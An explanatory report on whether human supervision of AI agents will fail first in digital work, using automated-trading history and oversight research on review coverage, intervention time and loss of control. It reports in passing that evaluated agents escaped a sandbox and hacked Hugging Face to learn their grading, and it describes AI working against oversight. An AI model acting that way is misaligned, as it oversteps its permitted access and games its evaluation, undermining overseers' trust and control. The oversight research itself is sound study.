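# Will human oversight of AI be lost first in purely digital domains? The evidence from automated trading and from AI agents

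## What human oversight means when software acts by itself

Human oversight means that people supervise an automated system and have the authority to change what it does or stop it. Most large frameworks for governing AI treat human oversight as indispensable, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). The European Union's AI Act, for instance, makes it a central safeguard for high-risk systems.

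Oversight was simple to arrange when people did the work themselves. On the floor of a commodity exchange, a trade happened only when one trader shouted that he wanted to sell at a certain price and another shouted that he wanted to buy at it, a procedure described in the Open Risk Manual's *Open Outcry Price Determination Method*. A modern trading program reads prices from a data feed and sends, changes and cancels orders at what the FIA's *EPTA Electronic trading glossary* calls "a rate of action only computers can maintain". The people responsible for the program see the results on a screen, mostly after it has sent the orders.

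Trading went through this change early. AI agents are now bringing it to programming, research and office work, raising the question of whether people will lose oversight in these fields before they lose oversight of vehicles, weapons or power stations. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as losing oversight.

### Exchanges, orders and trading programs

An exchange is an organised marketplace where members trade shares, futures or other contracts under common rules. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain quantity, either at a stated price or "at whatever price is obtainable" (*Futures Glossary*, published by the CFTC, the US futures regulator). Unmatched orders wait in the exchange's order book, where other traders can see them. A market maker is a firm that keeps both buy and sell offers in the book so that others can trade when they wish. It earns the small gap between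 its two prices and has to keep adjusting both as the market moves.

Electronic trading means only that computers match the orders, and a person may have entered every one. In algorithmic trading, a program also decides some part of the order, such as its timing, price or size. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, applies this distinction strictly in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Trading is algorithmic if a program chose the price, even when a trader must authorise each order before it leaves the firm, but not if the program only alerts a trader to an opportunity. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

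High-frequency trading is the fastest kind of algorithmic trading and depends on reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second. The FCA's *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*, an entry in the British regulator's handbook, defines it by equipment that cuts transmission delays (often servers placed beside the exchange's own), no human intervention in individual trades, and a high rate of messages, meaning orders, quotes and cancellations. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) sets the threshold for a high rate at an average of two messages a second in any single instrument, or four a second across all instruments on a venue. Even at two messages a second, an eight-hour day produces 57,600 messages, and a supervisor who spent ten seconds on each would need 160 hours to review them.

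### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, without a person directing each step. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an example in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a small office vending business to run. Claude was told to stock what employees wanted, set prices and make a profit. It found suppliers for the drinks employees requested, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the business lost money.

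A trading algorithm has a narrow job, and ESMA expects firms to test each algorithm before use and again after any material change. An agent's job is much more open-ended. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that testing beforehand cannot cover it in the same way, because nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take. The harm an agent can do depends on its permissions as well as its ability. Zhu and Cai point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) that a weak model may hold broad credentials and a model that reasons well may have no authority to act.

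### In the loop, on the loop, and limits set in advance

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), compare this person to a gate, because the process can produce nothing without their approval. In trading, this person is the trader who authorises an order, or a batch of orders, before the firm's system submits it. With an AI agent, the person usually approves high-impact actions, such as payments, through a confirmation prompt. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats such prompts as necessary where the agent's actions are irreversible.

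With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead, whereas at a gate it would stop. A trading firm's risk desk is on the loop when it monitors a running program's orders and losses and can stop the program's activity at once with a kill switch. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) gives the example of a Salesforce customer service product that uses AI agents. Supervisors read the agents' live conversations, see flags about the customer's mood, and move a chat to a human colleague when they think it necessary.

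Advance limits are rules that people build into a system beforehand and that apply without anyone acting at the time. Examples include a cap on order size and a circuit breaker, a market rule that automatically halts trading when prices move too far too fast. The CFTC traces the term "circuit breaker" to a US government report of January 1988, after the crash of October 1987.

Baum and colleagues illustrate the oversight of AI agents with a "Secretary Agent" that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. She would lose the time she hoped to save if she approved every reply, but if she only checked general patterns now and then, she could miss a single message that revealed unpublished results. They propose that she set out in advance what the agent may do, what it may not do and which matters it must bring to her, then read the logs and revise the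 rules.

One machine can combine all of these arrangements. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A person can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand. Limits set in advance are the only form of control that works however fast the machine acts, but they require someone to have foreseen the danger.

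### Three measures of oversight

Knowing that a person is in or on the loop tells us little about how well the supervision works. For that it helps to measure three things:

- **Review coverage** is the share of a system's actions that a person examines before or soon after they take effect.
- **Intervention time** is the time people need to notice a fault, decide what to do and stop the system. A kill switch shortens only the last of these steps.
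- **Comprehension** is the ability of the responsible people to explain what the system did and why.

Review coverage, comprehension and time to intervene can each fail while the other two hold. For example, a program might pay small refunds under a one-page rule, with the money leaving the bank overnight. A clerk checks ten of each day's thousand payments. Coverage is only 1 per cent, but the clerk can explain any payment and has hours to cancel a bad batch. If the payments instead went out instantly and a larger staff checked every one within the hour, coverage and comprehension would be complete, but the money would be gone before anyone could act.

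People can fail to understand an agent's work even when they have the time and the will to check it. Coding agents often deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed change to a software project that others can review before it is final. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs. When their oversight failed, they had not produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and some misread the evidence they had. They felt about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

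Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related problem, approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated permission prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. They also mention an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong.

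A log of approvals gives at best an upper bound on oversight coverage, because a reflexive click and a careful reading leave the same entry. Coverage also depends on what is counted. The software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents at work and relied on reviewing the final output. Their coverage could be high as a share of finished results but was close to zero as a share of the steps the agent took. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can review, and warns that this can go on unnoticed long before any particular failure slips through.

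### When software outruns supervision

Software has outrun supervision when three conditions hold at once: people review only a small share of its actions, it can cause harm before they can intervene, and no limits set in advance make up for these gaps.

High-frequency trading meets the first two conditions every working day. Nobody reads 57,600 messages, and nobody can cancel an order that was filled a millisecond after it was sent. Whether humans still supervise such trading therefore depends on whether its limits keep the worst outcome to a size that the firm and the market can bear. A car's emergency braking is similar. Few people would call it unsupervised if engineers had set its thresholds well and kept revising them.

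The criterion leaves out understanding because people can sometimes set safe limits on a machine they cannot explain. Understanding still matters indirectly, since staff who do not understand a program take longer to recognise a fault and are more likely to set the limits in the wrong place. There is also no exact figure at which coverage becomes "low" or a limit becomes sufficient. Those are judgements about how much damage can happen before a person or a rule stops it, and they can differ between firms in the same sector.

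### What counts as purely digital

A domain is purely digital if its inputs, actions and immediate effects all lie in computer systems. Trading, coding and online advertising qualify. The definition is limited to immediate effects because almost any digital action eventually affects the physical world. A futures trade, for example, first changes entries in a ledger and may later change what a farmer gets for wheat.

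Some cases are both digital and physical. Software that runs a power grid sends digital commands, but their first effect is on the current in a line. A drone may navigate entirely by software, but it can still hit someone. A warehouse may use both a program that reorders stock, which is digital work, and robots that carry shelves, which is physical work.

Digital work can cause harm too. Zhu and Cai note that a short call from one program to another may affect a live bank or hospital. Physical systems add other difficulties, including unreliable sensors, wear, and consequences that nobody can undo.

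### The dispute over "loss of control"

Much of the writing on this subject uses the phrase "loss of control", but researchers do not agree on what it means. One policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date".

One of the main differences between definitions of loss of control is whether the loss must be lasting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition because it limits the subject to catastrophes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a wider definition, covering any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a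 model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, observes that a loss under the code's definition need not be irreversible. It suggests three degrees: "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which is very damaging and hard to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

Sources also disagree over whether loss of control requires the AI to resist. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues adopt a distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, and passive loss, in which people hand over decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust until the decisions are too complex or opaque to oversee. They review 19 studies and rate the active kind "weakly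 plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They don't assess the passive kind, so their rating doesn't address whether speed and volume will cause supervision to lapse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both kinds as loss of control.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), object that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, control comes in degrees, and any discussion of it has to specify who has it and at what level. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control over its own work.

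Their definition also counts a firm as in control when its programs trade profitably within sound limits, even though nobody examines the orders, because the firm is getting what it set out to get. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists a similar point, that owning far superior software does not generally seem to disempower people, as the main reply to the fear that people will cede decisions to AI because it is better, cheaper or faster. The reply is strong as long as the software's owners can tell when it has stopped serving their goals and can act in time. The three measures track these abilities.

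This report uses "loss of control" narrowly, to mean that supervision has lapsed in one sector by the criterion above. This is closest to passive loss of control, and no AI needs to resist anyone for it to happen. The loss need not be permanent, since a firm can regain supervision by slowing its agents down, hiring more reviewers or writing better limits.

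## Theory: why supervision might fail first in digital work, and why it might not

Several mechanisms could make people lose supervision of purely digital work before they lose it elsewhere. These mechanisms should be considered separately because a sector can have one without the others, and some also make supervision easier.

A program that acts within milliseconds leaves people no time to intervene, but even a much slower agent can produce more work than people can review. Someone could stop an agent that sends one email every ten seconds after a few bad messages, but it sends 8,640 emails a day, far more than one person could read with care. Copying agents multiplies the volume. A company that wants a hundred more clerks has to recruit and train them, while a company that wants a hundred more agents mainly has to pay for computing power. Catalini, Hui and Wu point out in *Some Simple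 Economics of AGI* (2026) that a manager who can judge one agent's output may still lack the hours to oversee a hundred running together. Copies of one model also tend to share its faults, so the same mistake can appear in all of them at once.

Computers can also check many digital results. A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, reports certain errors in milliseconds. Developers can use these checks to train a model through many rounds of trial and error, and buyers can soon see whether a product works. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. AI should therefore become capable early at digital work that is easy to check. But automatic checks also help supervisors, because a test can block faulty code without anyone reading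 it, as long as someone thought to test for that fault.

Automating digital work requires no new physical equipment. A haulage firm cannot replace its drivers until someone builds lorries that can drive themselves, whereas an accounts department can give an agent a login to software the department already uses. Competition also gives firms a reason to let agents act without waiting for a person's approval.

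### How quickly review coverage can fall

A simple formula gives review coverage:

review coverage = reviewer-minutes available ÷ (actions × minutes per review), capped at 1

A hypothetical software company has ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day checking changes made by coding agents, for a total of 3,600 minutes. The agents produce 300 changes a day and a careful review takes 12 minutes, so the reviewers have just enough time to review every change. Now suppose the agents' output doubles every four months and the number of reviewers stays the same.

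| Month | Changes a day | Review coverage | Reviewers needed for full coverage | Time per change if ten people look at everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100% | 10 | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 600 | 50% | 20 | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 1,200 | 25% | 40 | 3 minutes |
| 12 | 2,400 | 12.5% | 80 | 90 seconds |
| 24 | 19,200 | 1.6% | 640 | 11 seconds |

The company could report full coverage for the whole two years if its reviewers spent less and less time on each change. The formula is meaningful only if "minutes per review" stays fixed at the time a careful review takes.

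Software that halved the review time would delay the decline by one doubling period, or four months, but would not end it. If the agents' changes became harder to check, so that a review took twice as long by month 12, coverage would then be about 6 per cent instead of 12.5 per cent.

This argument depends on output growing faster than the capacity to check it. The company could hire more reviewers or limit its agents' output, and it might not need 19,200 changes a day.

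### When harm arrives before people can stop it

Low coverage does little damage if people can still catch a fault in time. They can't when:

time until serious harm < intervention time

Suppose an agent pays 50 invoices a minute, averaging £200 each, and a fault makes it pay fraudulent ones. The firm loses £10,000 a minute. If staff need 15 minutes to notice, 10 to decide what to do and 1 to stop the agent, the firm loses £260,000. An instant kill switch would save only £10,000 of that. If the agent worked ten times faster and staff took just as long to respond, the firm would lose £2.6 million.

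Sampling makes better use of scarce reviewers, although coverage stays low. At month 24 the software company's reviewers can still examine 300 of the day's 19,200 changes properly. If a fault affects one change in a hundred and they choose at random, their sample has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of containing at least one faulty change. If they recognise the fault only half the time, their chance of catching it falls to about 78 per cent. By the end of the day, however, the agents have made 192 faulty changes. Sampling is also unlikely to catch a single disastrous change, which the reviewers have a 1.6 per cent chance of picking.

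Batching can raise coverage sharply. If the 19,200 changes consist of 300 groups, each making the same edit in 64 places, ten people can review one edit per group and cover everything again. This works only if the changes in each group are alike. Holding each batch until someone approves it also prevents harm before review, but it delays the changes, and one mistaken approval releases 64 errors at once.

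Limits set in advance can improve both results. If the company confines 95 per cent of changes to test systems where they can do no damage, 960 a day still need human review, and the reviewers can check 31 per cent of those. In the invoice example, a cap of £50,000 on payments in any hour would stop the agent after five minutes, even if nobody was watching. A cap of £1,000 on each invoice would not help, since the fraudulent ones average £200. Holding every payment for an hour could prevent the loss if staff noticed the fault before the money left the account.

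A spending cap that works when no one is watching differs from oversight in the everyday sense. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) discusses a definition of control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", which contrasts with oversight as monitoring what others do. A firm could lose most of its ability to monitor and still keep much of its control.

### Why supervisors may get worse at the job

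The arithmetic treats reviewers as equally good from one month to the next. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, gave reasons to doubt this in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave that operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She cited vigilance research in which even motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened.

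She also noted that if a computer has the job because it decides better or faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them by working out the answer again. Where people must follow the decisions in detail, she argued, the computer should work by methods and at a speed they can follow. Following that advice gives up some of the advantage that led the firm to automate. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large for the machine to correct and the operator has to take over.

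Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators lose practice as automation improves. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people who oversee AI. This reasoning applies to physical as well as digital work.

The sociologist Charles Perrow looked at the system around the operator. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack for delay or improvisation. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine and spread before anyone understands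 them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. He saw no easy way to organise against them, because complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict procedures settled in advance. Extra safety devices can also add new interactions.

Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that well-trained organisations can run such systems with very few accidents. Perrow's categories are also hard to measure, and analysts may call a system complex and tightly coupled only after it has failed. But research on software supports his point about interactions. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, review research on groups of people and machines and conclude that nobody can deduce the collective outcome from the behaviour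 of either alone. In simulations, for example, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, which a firm could miss if it tested only its own algorithm.

Coupling also varies widely within digital work. A trader cannot take back a filled order, but a pull request can wait over a weekend without harm. A company removes that slack if it lets an agent approve and release its own code, so tight coupling in software is often a choice.

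### Checking as the scarce resource

Catalini and colleagues build an economic theory around the shortage of reviewers. They give every task two costs, which in slightly simplified form are:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

Difficulty here means roughly how much information the task requires. Feedback delay is the time before anyone can tell whether the result was good. Firms automate a task when automation costs less than paying a person, and they can afford to check the work when checking costs less than a budget set by the task's value. Tasks that are cheap to automate fall into what the three economists call the "Safe Industrial Zone" if firms can afford to check them, and into the "Runaway Risk Zone" if they can't.

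As computing power grows, the cost of automating a task falls, but nothing comparable lowers the cost of verifying the work. Experienced people check faster, but their wages may rise by more than their speed. Catalini and colleagues expect a widening "measurability gap", which they define as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check.

The gap can understate the problem because the tasks agents can do cheaply may not be the ones people can afford to check. If each group made up 60 per cent of tasks, the gap would be zero. But if only 40 per cent of tasks were in both groups, agents could still cheaply do another 20 per cent that nobody could afford to check.

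The model only partly supports "digital first". Feedback takes milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment, so much routine coding should be quick to verify. Catalini and colleagues note that the first widely adopted AI products were for tasks such as chat and short pieces of code, where people could check the output in seconds. On this theory, supervision should fail first in digital tasks whose faults stay hidden, as when a security flaw surfaces years after release. These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions, and the paper does not estimate the two cost curves for any industry.

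Catalini and colleagues warn that using one AI system to check another may not remove the shortage of reviewers, because systems with the same blind spots will miss each other's errors. They also expect the supply of human experts to shrink, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing it. They cite a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fall is consistent with a future shortage of reviewers but does not establish one.

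Their model also includes forces that could close the gap. Monitoring tools could condense an agent's behaviour into signals that experts can process, simulated practice could train reviewers faster, and developers could build systems that switch to cautious behaviour when supervision weakens.

### Would competition force people out?

A firm has a reason to skip checks that cost more than they save it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a check costs £12 and always works, and that one action in a thousand causes £20,000 of damage. The damage averages £20 per action, so checking is worthwhile for society as a whole. But if half the damage falls on outsiders, the firm spends £12 to save £10. It will stop checking unless the law, its insurer or its customers make it pay for more of the harm.

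Competition adds to this pressure. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers warned in 2024 that organisations might have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions" or lose to those that did. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument to whole societies. Economies and states have served people's interests partly because they depended on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, the dependence weakens, and organisations that insist on human involvement face costs that their rivals avoid. Each decision to delegate a little more may be sensible, but together these decisions can lead to an outcome that few of the organisations would have chosen.

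In an interview reported by Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Christian Catalini doubts that calls to restrict AI to assisting human workers can survive competitive pressure. He would rather change firms' incentives to verify AI's outputs.

The argument is strongest where the gain goes to whoever acts first. A trader who waits ten minutes for approval may miss the price, while a law firm that spends an extra day reviewing a contract may lose nothing. Competition can still push firms to reduce slow checks because they are expensive, but that pressure is weaker and depends on how much a mistake would cost the firm.

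### The case that supervision can hold

Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* replies directly to Bengio and Hinton, but starts by conceding part of their case. Its author tried a coding agent that asked permission before running potentially harmful commands, but the author often didn't understand the requests and soon gave blanket approval for many of them. The author proposes relying less on approvals. An employee needs enough access for a whole week of varied work, the author argues, but a user can run a fresh copy of an agent for each task and confine it to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with only the files that the task needs. Nobody has to watch the agent there, and if the result is bad, the user can delete the copy and start again.

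Software companies also have safeguards developed for human programmers. Version control records each change so that someone can reverse it, automatic tests catch many faults, and a company can release new code to 1 per cent of its users first. Few factories or hospitals can undo an action so easily. On this argument, digital work could be among the easiest to supervise.

These safeguards have weaknesses. *Useful Is Not Governable*, an essay on what trading can teach about AI agents, describes how a company may gradually give an assistant powers that nobody would have granted all at once, by connecting one more database and later automating the final click. It adds that a position limit has a clear meaning in trading, whereas an agent may need separate limits on messages, spending, data access and irreversible actions. Some digital actions, such as leaking a file, cannot be undone. Sandboxes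 can also fail. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, recount how hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation gained internet access and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded.

Organisations may also adopt agents more slowly than the technology allows. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them, and they see limits on speed at each stage. They expect people to stay in control of AI and to spend a growing share of their work controlling it. They envisage people using auditing, fail-safes, circuit breakers and mathematical proofs that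 software meets its specification, not only approving each step.

This position challenges the worked example because reviewer-minutes would grow with the agents' output, and limits set in advance would reduce the need for review. It also doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. Narayanan and Kapoor later restated it in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, where they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so better technical design cannot remove them. Their example of institutional delay is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the cost.

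In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan kept the main claim, expecting capabilities to keep improving quickly but human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. However, they criticise resistance to self-driving cars and want institutions to reform. They also call resilience, a society's ability to absorb failures and recover, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

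Liability gives managers a reason to be cautious. Understanding AI observes that banks and health-care companies could already work faster by cutting reviews, but mostly don't, because a serious mistake would cost them more than the speed would earn. Regulation may add less pressure in the near term. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and that many agents may not count as high-risk.

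Even if adoption is slow across the economy, a few sectors could lose supervision early. If organisations and physical processes set the pace, the first should be the sectors they slow down least. Understanding AI argues that review adds little delay because carrying out a plan usually takes far longer than checking it. For example, a month spent reviewing the design of a factory hardly matters if construction takes two years. A software release or a payment has no construction phase, so the same review would add proportionally more delay.

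This suggests that the risk of losing oversight depends on the time between a decision and its effect. That time is often shorter in digital work, but a company can add a delay to most of it. Some physical systems, such as weapons that intercept missiles, leave people only seconds to intervene. If speed is what matters, "digital first" is a rough approximation that overstates the danger in slow office work and understates it in fast physical machines.

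### What each view predicts

The views differ most over slow digital work, such as drafting contracts or maintaining internal software, where a person could review the result without much delay. If people lose supervision there too, the volume of work and the effort of checking it must be enough to cause the loss, even without speed. A fall in the share of work reviewed is only weak evidence of such a loss, because a firm may have replaced reading everything with sampling and sound limits.

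| What to observe | Digital work goes first | Speed decides | Institutions keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of sectors | Even slow digital work outruns supervision before most physical systems do | Fast systems outrun it first, both digital and physical | Few sectors outrun it, and those with weak liability are the most exposed |
| Human time spent checking | Grows much more slowly than agents' output | Falls behind mainly where actions cannot wait | Grows with output, or effective limits reduce the need for it |
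| Approval steps | Firms drop them even where a delay would cost little | Firms drop them where a delay would lose the business | Firms keep them for costly or irreversible actions |
| Serious failures | Include slow faults that went unread for weeks | Mostly unfold within seconds or minutes | Stay small because limits or reversals contain them |
| Response to failures | Firms soon restore the agents' freedom under competitive pressure | Firms add automatic limits and delays to fast systems | Firms, insurers and regulators tighten supervision, and the changes last |

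## Market records: how fast machines replaced human traders

Decades of trading records track two separate changes. Computers took over matching orders, and programs took over deciding which orders to place. The first change can advance far ahead of the second. Computers matched about 99 per cent of the volume in dairy futures at the Chicago exchange group CME between late 2016 and late 2018, yet people entered 76 per cent of it by hand, according to Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*. In US shares, both changes were nearly complete by 2019, when electronic trading made up 99.9 per cent of volume and algorithmic trading 92 per cent, according to *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025).

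### The New York trading floor

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) ran an auction for each stock on its floor. A specialist, the member responsible for that stock, carried out every trade by hand, and floor brokers could take part. In 1976 the exchange introduced DOT, a system that delivered orders electronically. DOT accepted only 100-share orders at first and larger ones later, but the specialist still had to complete each trade.

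*The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) collects estimates of the share of the exchange's volume traded by specialists and floor brokers. This share was about 70 per cent in 1990–91, 55 per cent in 1997 and roughly half in 1999. It began to fall noticeably in 2002, when the exchange started showing its order book to traders off the floor. It was just over 20 per cent by June 2006 and under 10 per cent by mid-2007.

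One way to measure the acceleration is to ask how long the share would take to halve at the pace of each period:

halving time = years elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(share at start ÷ share at end)

| Period | Floor's share of volume | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 to 1997 | 70% to 55% | about 19 years |
| Early 1999 to June 2006 | about 50% to just over 20% | about 6 years |
| June 2006 to mid-2007 | just over 20% to under 10% | a year or less |

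The yearly loss grew from about 2 percentage points in the first period to 4 in the second and more than 10 in the third. The halving time would have shortened even with a steady loss of a few points a year, because the same loss is a larger fraction of a smaller share.

The series do not fit together exactly. The figures for the 1990s come from separate studies. The data for 1999 to June 2006 cover the whole exchange, while the later data cover 500 stocks and leave out opening, closing and privately arranged trades. Hendershott and Moulton warn that the two series do not line up in June 2006, so part of the fall in the final year probably reflects a change in measurement.

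The exchange was also losing business to its rivals. By mid-2008 it handled about 25 per cent of the trades in its listed stocks, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. If the floor handled a tenth of those trades, it accounted for about 2.5 per cent of trading in those stocks.

Speed was a large part of the reason. According to the SEC Historical Society, the average trade on the exchange took two minutes in 1984 and 14 seconds in 2005, when electronic rivals needed a second or less. Catherine Kinney, the exchange's president in the mid-2000s, recalled that officials already knew the specialist system could not handle the volume the exchange needed to compete.

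Regulation then put slow exchanges at a greater disadvantage. In 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules under which traders could not normally bypass a better price on another exchange, but could ignore it if that exchange could not respond within a second. Hendershott and Moulton conclude that this effectively ruled out traditional floor trading, because people are too slow. Regulation helped to push people out in this case, whereas the previous section treated it mainly as something that keeps them involved.

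### What the Hybrid reform changed

The NYSE responded with its Hybrid market, which it introduced stock by stock between October 2006 and January 2007. Until then, an order could execute without the specialist only if it stated a price, covered no more than 1,099 shares and carried a special code. Hybrid raised the limit to a million shares, admitted orders without a stated price and made automatic execution the default. It also let specialists trade through their own algorithms, so some of the remaining "floor" volume may have come from programs.

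Hendershott and Moulton used the staggered introduction to study its effects. They picked 500 NYSE stocks, 50 from each tenth of the market by company size, and paired each with a Nasdaq stock of similar price and total value. They measured how each NYSE stock changed between the 20 trading days before its switch and the 20 days after, then subtracted the change in its Nasdaq partner. This removes movements that affected the whole market, which matters because almost half the stocks switched at the beginning of December 2006.

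The floor's share fell from 15 to 11 per cent around the switch. The time an order took fell from seven seconds to about two for the largest fifth of companies, and from 37 seconds to 16 for the smallest fifth.

Trading also became slightly more expensive. Hendershott and Moulton measured the effective spread, which is roughly what an investor loses by buying a share and immediately selling it. For all but the smallest fifth of companies, the spread rose by 0.53 hundredths of a percentage point relative to the Nasdaq partners. On a $10,000 holding, that adds 53 cents to a cost of about $5.56. The smallest companies showed no clear change.

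The gap between the highest and lowest prices within five minutes widened as well. A second measure of volatility, based on quoted prices, barely changed at first but rose over a full year. These results are relative to matched Nasdaq stocks. Costs and volatility on the NYSE fell over that year, but by less than they did for the Nasdaq stocks.

Hendershott and Moulton attribute the extra cost to a loss of cooperation. Floor traders dealt with the same people every day and could withhold favours from anyone who exploited private information at their expense. Before the reform, trades among floor traders moved prices less than purely electronic trades did, and afterwards they moved prices more. This fits the explanation, but the analysis assumes that the reform affected costs only by shrinking the floor. Automatic execution could have raised costs directly, for instance by letting one large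 order run through several prices. If the explanation is right, floor traders had informally supervised one another, and that supervision was lost when they left.

### How London lost the Bund

The NYSE took 30 years to go from delivering orders electronically to executing them automatically by default. The market for Bund futures, contracts on ten-year German government bonds, moved much faster once the advantage had shifted to electronic trading. The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (Liffe) launched the contract in 1988 and traded it by open outcry. In 1990 a group of German banks founded the Deutsche Terminbörse, an electronic exchange that competed with Liffe for Bund futures trading and later became part of Eurex.

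*Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (Pirrong, 2005) describes a contest between Liffe and the German exchange that moved slowly for years. The German exchange had 24 per cent of Bund trading by 1993 and about 35 per cent at the start of 1997. Liffe lost about 1.1 percentage points a month during 1997 and 8 points a month between January and July 1998. The Independent reported that Liffe's traders held a minute's silence when the June 1998 contract expired. By October 1998, Liffe had practically none of the trading, 21 months after it had held 65 per cent.

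When this shift began, the German exchange's advantage was that it was cheaper to use, not that it offered better prices on the screen. Price Waterhouse estimated that carrying out a trade by open outcry cost about three times as much as doing so electronically, including labour and equipment. Pirrong found that the gap between buying and selling prices differed little across the two exchanges until Liffe's share had fallen below 20 per cent. Until late 1997, large trades moved the price less in London.

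In January 1998 the German exchange cut its fees so far that medium and large traders paid nothing for an additional trade. Its share rose by 17 percentage points that month. Liffe did not cut its own fees until late March. Traders prefer to be where others trade because it is easier to find a buyer or seller there, so once the two markets were close in size, each departure made Liffe less attractive to those who stayed. Pirrong estimates that a cost difference of about 3 per cent was enough to tip the market. He quotes a former chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange as saying that an established exchange has already lost to a rival when its share is down to 45 per cent.

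The German exchange needed more than low costs to get that far. The banks that owned it sent it their orders while it was small, and from March 1996 traders could use its screens in London. In March 1997 the CFTC allowed the exchange's terminals in the United States, and by October they produced 18 per cent of its Bund volume.

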